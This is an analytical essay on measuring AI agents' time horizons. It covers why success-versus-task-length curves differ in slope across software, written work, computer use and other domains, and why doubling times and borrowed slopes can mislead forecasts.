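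The order in which raters saw the models' answers may also have affected the slope. Until February 2026 the order was fixed, and the slope in that data is 0.36 per tenfold increase in task length. After Mertens and colleagues began to shuffle the answers, it was 0.24. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things may also have changed between the two periods. The switch to shuffling may explain why the slope was higher in the April version than in the July version. Both figures are far below METR's.

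#### No files and no tools

The study also excludes work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which follows from putting everything an AI needs into one prompt. An AI that writes a single reply can't make some of the mistakes that can build up over a long task, such as clicking the wrong button or forgetting something it found hundreds of steps earlier.

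AIs did far worse on work that had to be delivered as finished projects. *New MIT research overturns prior view*, MIT FutureTech's announcement of the April version, mentions findings that AIs were still failing on more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Freelance clients expect usable files, while the raters in the MIT study only had to judge a page or two of text.

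## Why some curves are steeper than others

Measured slopes run from nearly zero for healthcare practitioners' written tasks to about 1.4 per doubling for competitive programming. Part of this variation comes from the work itself, because a long task can give an AI more chances to go wrong. But researchers can also flatten a curve by how they choose the tasks, estimate their lengths or combine the results.

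### One mistake can be enough

Suppose a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and an AI gets each step right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, it gets two right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* right with probability *p*ⁿ. If the number of steps is also proportional to task length, doubling the length squares the chance of success:

chance of success = ½^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

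*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares the fall in success rates on longer tasks to radioactive decay. In this comparison, an AI's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. An AI with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

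The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six AIs and judged by eye that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord has since changed position, concluding that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

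A constant failure rate gives a steep curve, as in the self-driving estimate. The slope it gives is never below 0.69 per doubling of task length, so a constant failure rate alone can't explain METR's slope of 0.6 or the 0.08 for written work.

Making an AI more reliable at each step, like making its clicks more accurate, moves the curve to longer tasks without changing its steepness. But according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), real models' accuracy per step isn't constant, and they may correct their own mistakes.

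What does affect steepness is how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with task length. Mertens and colleagues offer a formula for this:

dependent steps = constant × (task length)^γ

If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps. If γ is close to 0, it has hardly any more. The number of steps an AI can take before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts, and the AI succeeds if that number is at least as large as the task requires. Mertens and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this number follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with a width of σ. The result is exactly a logistic success curve, with a slope per tenfold increase in task length of:

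slope = γ ÷ σ

If γ is 1 on METR's tasks, a slope of 2.0 per tenfold increase in task length implies that σ is 0.5. With the same σ, the slope of 0.27 for written work implies that γ is about 0.14, so a task that takes ten times as long needs only about 1.4 times as many dependent steps. That is plausible for the MIT study, where an AI writes a page or two however long the task would take a person. But the slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so γ could also be 1 for written work if σ were 3.7. Mertens and colleagues say that their results don't depend on this interpretation.

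If dependent steps are the main cause, tasks that require long chains of actions should have steeper curves than questions answered in one go. The data broadly fit this. Slopes are about 0.5 to 0.6 for software and long computer-use tasks, but 0.08 for written answers and mostly 0.1 to 0.3 for questions about videos. Competitive programming is an exception, with the steepest curve even though its solutions are short programs. Its harder problems probably need cleverer ideas rather than more steps.

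### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Ord notes in a footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. Averaging over easier and harder tasks flattens the curve, even if the AI has a constant failure rate on each task. The table shows an imaginary benchmark in which half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes.

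| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 160 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The average success rate falls by only 0.52 log-odds each time task length doubles, although it would fall by at least 0.69 for either kind of task alone. At 40 minutes, the AI fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its successes come almost entirely from the easy ones.

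In real benchmarks, difficulty usually varies continuously. Nguyen and Fithian therefore average the AI's chance of success over a bell curve of difficulties at each task length. A standard approximation gives the effect on the slope:

average slope ≈ slope for tasks of equal difficulty ÷ √(1 + 0.35 × spread²)

The *spread* is the standard deviation of difficulty in log-odds units. The 0.35 is about 1 ÷ 1.7², where 1.7 is the standard deviation of a normal distribution whose cumulative curve closely resembles a logistic curve.

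With a spread of 3, the square root is √(1 + 3.15), or about 2.04, which roughly halves the slope. That spread is wide but not absurd. If the AI completes half of the tasks overall, it would have a 95% chance on a task one standard deviation easier than average and a 5% chance on a task one standard deviation harder.

METR's tasks seem to vary a lot in difficulty even at the same length, since repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way. If the spread in difficulty were 3, METR's slope of 0.6 would correspond to a slope of about 1.2 for tasks of equal difficulty. Whether the curve describes a typical task or an average over all tasks matters most at high success rates. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that this choice changes the 80% horizon about tenfold.

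Difficulty spread should make curves flatter for mixed collections of work than for uniform ones. Competitive programming and the MIT study fit this pattern, but spread can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the METR and MIT slopes. Reducing a slope of 0.6 to 0.08 would take a spread of about 12. At the 50% horizon, an AI would then have either a below 10% or an above 90% chance of success on about six tasks in seven.

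The variety of occupations does not seem to be the reason either. Comparing tasks within the same occupation makes the MIT curve even flatter, so any large spread would have to exist within occupations. Repeated attempts at each example could show whether it does, but the MIT study gave each model only one.

### Errors in task length

Random errors in task length flatten a curve by mixing short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues used simulations to estimate how large these errors would have to be to explain their flat curve. They started from a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, which they estimated from METR's data, and added random errors to the task lengths in their survey. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error.

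The slope fell to the 0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. With errors that large, a two-hour task would have a 50% chance of being labeled as shorter than 22 minutes or longer than 11 hours. The researchers call this implausible, though they accept that smaller errors may have flattened their curve somewhat.

The required error is probably smaller than 5.5. The simulation treats the recorded lengths as correct and adds errors to them, but they already contain any errors the raters made. Without the shortest 10% and the longest 10%, the recorded lengths range from half an hour to 25 hours, a ratio of 50 to 1. The simulated errors would widen that ratio to almost 2,000 to 1.

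If the errors are instead part of the 50-to-1 range, a median error of about 2.4-fold would reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. Reducing METR's own slope of 2.0 to 0.27 would take a median error of about 2.6-fold. Both calculations assume bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale. Errors of that size are plausible, because METR thinks that 80% of its researchers' and experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about twofold.

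This explanation requires the true task lengths to vary much less than the recorded ones, with a range of only about 7 to 1 in the first calculation and 4 to 1 in the second. That seems too narrow for a survey that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programs. Errors in length could therefore explain much of the gap between the studies, but probably not all of it.

Errors in task lengths should flatten curves most where the lengths come from one person's guess and least where several people were timed doing the task. When researchers give a group of tasks one typical length, as with LiveCodeBench's difficulty levels, the true lengths vary around it, but this flattens a curve much less than random mistakes about the lengths of individual tasks.

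The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. METR's correction method adds noise and then extrapolates back to zero noise. Zhao shows, for a related estimate, that this method gives a similar pattern under both kinds of error and that it overcorrects when the true lengths vary around a group label.

### Strong and weak AIs on one curve

Fitting one curve to many AIs makes it flatter, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does. At a given task length, strong AIs mostly succeed while weak ones mostly fail, so the combined success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

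Mertens and colleagues got a slope of only 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length from METR's data, while METR's own average is 2.0. Pooling could explain the difference, but they didn't publish the details of the check that produced their figure. If they fitted a single curve to all the AIs, the formula for difficulty spread gives a rough estimate of the effect, with differences between AIs replacing differences between tasks.

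The best AI in METR's original paper had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, almost 12 doublings longer than METR's shortest tasks, which take one second. If the AIs' horizons were evenly spaced over that range, pooling the AIs would lower the slope from 2.0 to about 1.3, which could account for most of the discrepancy. A wider range of horizons, or more AIs at the two ends, could account for the rest.

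Separate fits support this explanation. Zhao fitted METR's public data one AI at a time, and 15 of the 32 AIs in version 1.0 had slopes above 2.3 per tenfold increase in task length (0.69 per doubling). The slopes for o3 and GPT-5 were about 2.5. These are much closer to METR's average than to 1.08.

METR's earlier software error can't explain the discrepancy. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the error made the fitted slopes slightly too shallow, so the slopes would be even further from 1.08 without it.

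Pooling hardly affects the MIT curve because the AIs in that study had similar success rates. On one-hour tasks, large models succeeded 67% of the time and small ones 59%, a difference of 0.34 in log-odds. Even if the AIs' success rates had a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit, pooling would lower the slope by only 14%. Consistent with this, most of the individual models' curves were no steeper than the pooled one.

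Pooling can also affect human curves. METR's contractors completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AIs at correcting their mistakes, but he also points out that the slow decline could come from combining people of different ability, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

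### Making tasks longer on purpose

All these explanations concern comparisons between different tasks. Researchers can better isolate the effect of length by lengthening a task that an AI can do.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, in four domains with a benchmark called HORIZON. They measured task length in levels of extension instead of human time.

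| Domain | How the tasks grew | How success changed |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Joined several tasks into one | Collapsed after very few additions |
| Operating systems | Inserted steps, typically one or two permission checks per level | Stayed moderate until later levels, then fell sharply |
| Databases | Inserted steps, such as two or three filtering operations per level | Stayed moderate until later levels, then fell sharply |
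| Simulated robot arms | Combined several movements of objects | Fell from 93% to 7% for GPT-5 variants and from 96% to 4% for Claude |

The robot results fell much faster than independent steps would predict. GPT-5 variants succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as tasks got longer. If the longest tasks had eight parts, each as easy as the shortest task, the AI would complete 54% of them. It would take about 34 such parts for the success rate to fall to 7%. Combining movements must have added difficulty of its own.

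One possible reason for the steep decline is that the AI had to write the whole plan before the robot arms moved, so it couldn't notice a dropped cube and try again. It also had to keep track of where each object would be after every movement. But the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 27 attempts at each length, with the GPT-5 variants succeeding 25, 11, 7 and 2 times.

Some failures on websites had little to do with how hard any single step was. In one run, the AI read the total for a cancelled order, $365.42, but left the page without reporting it. It kept moving between the order history and a page of video games until it reached the 60-step limit.

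HORIZON shows that lengthening tasks can cause failure. Its results can't be used to rank the four domains by steepness, because one extra level can add another task on a website but only a permission check on an operating system. Joining unrelated tasks also doesn't produce a long task by METR's definition, which requires the parts to be connected.

Wang and colleagues' choice of tasks may exaggerate the first drop. For websites and operating systems, they began with only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in an earlier run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model might have done worse on a second try even without extra steps.

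#### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran a more controlled experiment with arithmetic. A model receives a starting number and two lists, then repeatedly multiplies the latest result by a number from the first list and adds a number from the second. A 24-step task is identical to the first half of a 48-step task. If length matters only because more steps give more chances to fail, the model should do equally well on the first 24 steps of both tasks.

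Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) at the short task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) at the long one. There was also a drop in three further experiments with new problems. One of these used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

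In the longer task, the models received longer lists and had to calculate more results. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked for only the first half of the results, adding a sentence to explain this.

| Part of the drop | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More results requested | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Added sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
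| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists had the largest effect on both models. Asking Qwen3-8B for more results had no clear effect in this experiment, though an earlier one found a drop of 3.7 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, far less than in most studies of long inputs. They also led the model to write longer reasoning, so it may have had trouble finding the right number in a longer list or keeping track of a longer calculation.

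When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about that of an ordinary 24-step task. Splitting a long job can therefore help, provided that someone can check the intermediate result.

The experiment covers two open models and one kind of arithmetic, and the models didn't use tools. If agents have the same problem, longer tasks would lower success both by adding steps and by making the existing steps harder. The success curve would then be steeper than the number of steps alone would make it.

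### Different causes can give the same curve

Zhao proves that a declining success curve usually can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. In the proof, the total risk accumulated over a task grows in proportion to task length raised to the power *k*. The risk per minute falls during a task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

Zhao lets tasks differ in difficulty and assumes the same mix of difficulties at every length. In this model, a logistic success curve is compatible with every *k* that meets one condition:

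*k* ≥ slope per doubling ÷ 0.69

For any such *k*, some mix of easy and hard tasks produces exactly the same curve. A slope of 0.55 fits a falling risk (*k* = 0.8), a constant risk or a rising risk (*k* = 2). The written-work slope of 0.08 rules out only values of *k* below about 0.12, so it provides almost no evidence about what happens during a task.

Steeper curves rule out more values of *k*. A slope of 1.4, as on LiveCodeBench, would imply a *k* of at least 2 and therefore a rising risk of failure. But this assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, which is probably false for LiveCodeBench because its task lengths come from the difficulty levels.

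Repeated attempts can narrow down *k* within the same model. The table shows tasks at the 50% horizon on the curve with a slope of 0.55:

| Risk of failure during a task | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rises (*k* = 2) | 50% | 43% |

When the risk of failure rises, tasks must vary more in difficulty to produce the same average curve. The AI then nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on more of the tasks, so two attempts at the same task more often have the same result.

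Zhao applied this test to METR's data. In version 1.0, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest AIs. In version 1.1, the main analysis pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest AIs, but when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results pointed to one for none of them.

Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The risk of failure could rise as the AI works through a task, or long tasks could be harder from their first step, as in the arithmetic experiment. Zhao proves that if each task's chance of success falls as the task gets longer, final results can't separate these explanations, however many times the AI repeats each task. To tell them apart, researchers would need tasks of different lengths that begin with comparable steps, and a record of whether the AI was still on track at a fixed point. Running the same task at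 two lengths isn't necessary, but it would also let them test whether length changes the AI's chances on individual tasks.

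## What happens when one domain's curve is used for another

When two domains have different slopes, using one domain's slope for the other gives wrong answers, regardless of why they differ. In 2025, METR had to borrow a slope from another domain for several benchmarks, and it tested how much error this introduced.

### METR's test of the assumed slope

METR's shortcut estimates a 50% horizon from a benchmark's overall score by assuming a slope of 0.6. METR compared these estimates with those from its full method on benchmarks for which it had detailed results. On METR's own suite, the two never differed by more than a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, the shortcut overestimated how fast horizons grew and greatly overestimated o4-mini's lead.

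The direction of the error is easiest to see if all the tasks in a benchmark have the same length. Count how many doublings separate that length from an AI's horizon. The shortcut gets this distance wrong by a fixed factor:

estimated distance = true distance × (true slope ÷ assumed slope)

LiveCodeBench's slope is roughly 1.4, so the shortcut multiplies each horizon's distance from the benchmark's typical task length by about 2.3. This makes horizons above that length too long and those below it too short, which exaggerates the growth from one to the other.

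Suppose every problem takes a person 20 minutes. One AI solves 30% of the problems, and another AI released a year later solves 80%.

| True slope | Older AI's horizon | Newer AI's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13 minutes | 40 minutes | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 7.5 minutes | 1 hour 39 minutes | 3.2 months |
| 0.3 | 3 minutes | 8 hours 12 minutes | 1.6 months |

The shortcut always gives the horizon in the middle row, whatever the true slope. Its estimate of the newer AI's horizon is two and a half times the true length if the slope is 1.4, and a fifth of the true length if the slope is 0.3.

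METR's result for GPQA Diamond doesn't fit this pattern. METR says the shortcut overstated growth there too, because the strongest AIs had low slopes. But low slopes should make the shortcut understate growth. An AI that answers most questions correctly has a longer horizon on a shallow curve than on a steep one, so assuming a slope of 0.6 should make the strongest AIs' horizons too short. METR also calls LiveCodeBench "the opposite" case, although it reports overstated growth for both, so one of the two descriptions may be a mistake.

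Differences in the data could also be responsible. The scores for the GPQA shortcut came from other sources, and METR excluded AIs with slopes below 0.25 from the detailed results, which would remove some of the longest horizons. The LiveCodeBench result is better evidence, because the arithmetic predicts it.

For computer use, the guessed slope of 0.6 seems to have been about right. If the shorter tasks of 2025 had slopes similar to the roughly 0.5 to 0.6 estimated from the longer tasks of 2026, METR understated the growth in horizons by at most a fifth.

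### Why doubling times mislead

Even when researchers have measured the slope in each domain, doubling times aren't comparable between domains. At a fixed task length, the log-odds of success rise by the slope with each doubling of the horizon, so:

months per doubling = slope ÷ monthly gain in log-odds

A short doubling time can come from rapid improvement or from a shallow curve. Mertens and colleagues found that the leading models' log-odds of success on written work rose by 0.41 a year, or 0.034 a month. Those models' log-odds fell by 0.093 with each doubling of task length, a slightly steeper slope than for all 41 models together. Dividing 0.093 by 0.034 gives a doubling time of 2.7 months.

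Software horizons have doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. With a slope of 0.6, that is a gain of 0.14 a month, four times the gain for written work, even though the horizon for written work seems to grow faster.

| Kind of work | Slope per doubling | Doubling time | Yearly gain in log-odds | A 50% success rate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 0.6 | 4.3 months | 1.7 | 84% |
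| Tesla self-driving | about 1 | 20 months | 0.6 | 63% |
| Written work | 0.09 | 2.7 months | 0.4 | 60% |

The time horizon of Tesla's driving software took seven times as long to double as the horizon for written work, but the chance of completing a given drive improved slightly faster than the chance of completing a given written task. This comparison depends on METR's assumption that the software is equally likely to fail at every moment of a drive. If the true slope for driving were 0.6, the yearly gain would be slightly smaller than for written work.

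Software's lead is more secure, because its yearly gain remains more than twice that of written work under two other estimates. Using METR's (2026) doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 lowers the gain to 1.1. Keeping the 4.3-month doubling time but using the lower slope that Mertens and colleagues got from METR's data gives 0.9.

Combining one domain's doubling time with another's slope produces bad forecasts. The horizon for written work doubles every 2.7 months. If its curve had a slope like METR's for software, a 50% success rate would rise to 94% in a year, but at the measured rate of improvement it would reach 60%. Combining software's doubling time with the slope for written work predicts that a 50% success rate on software tasks would rise to 56% in a year, instead of 84%.

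In an extreme case, with a slope of 0.01 and a yearly gain of 0.05, the horizon would double every 2.4 months, but a 50% success rate would rise only to 51% after a year.

#### Stricter standards

The same problem arises within the MIT study when the standard for success changes:

| Standard | Doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
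| Average worker's quality | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Superior quality | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as faster at the higher standards, which is true of the doubling times. Failure rates, however, took longer to halve. Neither column is a clean measure of speed, because the doubling time depends on the slope and the failure rate's halving time depends on how often the AI already succeeds:

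years for the failure rate to halve ≈ 0.69 ÷ (yearly gain in log-odds × success rate)

At a 70% success rate, the gain of 0.41 for written work halves the failure rate in about 2.4 years. At 30%, the same gain would take more than five years to do so. The yearly gain in log-odds avoids both problems, but few readers will find it intuitive.

#### Errors in task length

METR's doubling times hardly change when analysts allow for errors in the human completion times. METR explains that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the trend much. The written tasks cover a much narrower range, and most of their lengths are less precise, so their doubling time is less certain.

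Random errors in task length make the measured slope shallower but have little effect on the yearly gain, which comes from comparing older and newer models. If such errors had halved the slope for written work, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 2.7, even though the AIs had improved just as much.

### Different success rates, different rankings

The ranking of domains can depend on the success rate at which researchers compare them. Mertens and colleagues' fitted equation implies a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours on written work for a leading model released in August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was 3 hours 34 minutes on software. At a 50% success rate, then, the horizon was hundreds of times longer on written work than on software.

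At 80% the order reverses. The same equation gives an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes for written work, while a slope of 0.6 gives GPT-5 about 43 minutes on software. The two curves cross at tasks of about 73 minutes, where both predict a 72% success rate. Software has the higher success rate on shorter tasks and written work on longer ones. (The figure of 1,300 hours is far beyond the length of most tasks in the survey, and the two studies judged success differently.)

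Without a measured slope, we can be fairly certain of the 50% horizon of an AI that scores about 50% on a benchmark, but its 80% horizon could be almost anything. The table shows 80% horizons for two agents on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, again assuming that every task takes 155 seconds.

| Slope | Best agent in spring 2025 (42.5%) | Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 (83.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 seconds | 5 minutes |
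| 0.6 | 22 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| 1.4 | 67 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

The older agent's 80% horizon varies almost fiftyfold depending on the slope of the curve, while its 50% horizon varies only twofold. For Claude Opus 4.8, the 80% horizon is well determined, but the 50% horizon could be anywhere from six minutes to almost four hours. Scores near 80% are therefore the most useful for estimating 80% horizons.

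Horizon estimates remain somewhat uncertain even when the slope is measured. According to METR, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, on the best-measured tasks available.

METR notes that tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot may need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 98% horizon of 17 minutes if the slope is 1.4, 80 seconds if it is 0.6, and less than a second if it is 0.3.

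METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2% of them were broken, every AI would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same pace. This is reasonable for METR's own tasks, because the horizons at all success rates double together when the curve's slope stays the same. The expectation would be wrong wherever the curve gets flatter as AIs improve, as METR saw on GPQA Diamond and Video-MME.

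### From METR's hours to a company's hours

The dispute over AI companies' internal data shows how much can go wrong when a benchmark's curve is used for workplace tasks. Naam estimates from METR's chart that the best 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's. The ratios are much smaller, at 33 and 41, when both horizons are for the same model.

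Naam's conversion turns a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours of work on tasks like METR's. It doesn't show how long a task the model could handle in an office, or even in an AI company's research department.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. Either success on this work improved slowly, or the mix of tasks changed. For example, researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved. A different slope doesn't explain the slow growth, because the internal curve seems to be shallower than METR's, and on a shallower curve the same gain in log-odds makes the horizon grow faster. Nor does a constant share of impossible tasks, which would shorten the 80% horizon without slowing its growth.

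### Choosing a measure

In its 2025 comparison, METR found no domain in which horizons were clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. It expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even so, it thought that horizons might reach days or weeks within five years in domains where AIs could replace people for only seconds or minutes.

Time horizons vary widely between domains. METR later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while chess programs plausibly have horizons of years.

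The forecast of similar growth is less certain. METR had data on only one kind of work with short horizons, computer use, so it couldn't say whether such work would catch up or stagnate. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a program can easily score, and companies can readily train AIs on those. Epoch AI raises the same concern about the recent acceleration in AI progress, which it found mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

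The computer-use horizon has kept growing since then. It rose from roughly two minutes in spring 2025 to roughly ten minutes in November 2026, which implies a doubling about every eight months. At that pace, it would reach a working day in 2030, about when METR's five-year period ends.

Horizons are most useful for tracking progress in one domain over several years, when tasks vary widely in length and longer ones are clearly harder. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon.

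Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates at fixed task lengths, which remain meaningful even if the curve is flat. On written tasks of 5 minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But this measure can make progress seem to stall as AIs approach perfect scores, because the same gain in log-odds produces fewer percentage points there. The yearly log-odds gain on written tasks adds about 10 points to a success rate of 50% but less than 4 to one of 90%.

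Nguyen and Fithian accept horizons as a measure of ability if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work?
2. Can a single number for each task's difficulty, and another for each AI's ability, describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is it measured accurately?
4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AIs?
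5. Does the same proportional increase in human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Their two diagnostic plots address only the last two questions. Their rule of thumb for the fourth is that human time should account for at least about half the variation in difficulty. METR's suite meets that threshold overall, but it fails the fifth question because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Video length does badly on the fourth question.

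A benchmark that fails the fourth question can still be useful. Difficulties estimated from the AIs' results may still rank AIs well, and a better predictor than human time may exist. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in such cases researchers could plot the AIs' estimated abilities directly, giving up the convenience of minutes and hours. They think this could matter in robotics, where human time may not be the best way to describe a task. For example, the second it takes a person to pick up a wet glass is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a robot.

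For the kinds of work compared here, the evidence supports different choices:

| Kind of work | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% horizon, with the slope | Length predicts difficulty over most of the range |
| Computer use | Success by length, separately for each platform | Platforms differ too much for one horizon |
| Open mathematical problems | Number settled out of number tried | Nobody knows the human time |
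| Questions about videos | Percentage score | Running time predicts difficulty poorly |
| Written work | Success at fixed lengths | The slope is too shallow for a stable horizon |
| Self-driving | Average time between failures | It measures reliability directly |

None of these measures shows how much time an AI saves. METR says that calculating this would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.
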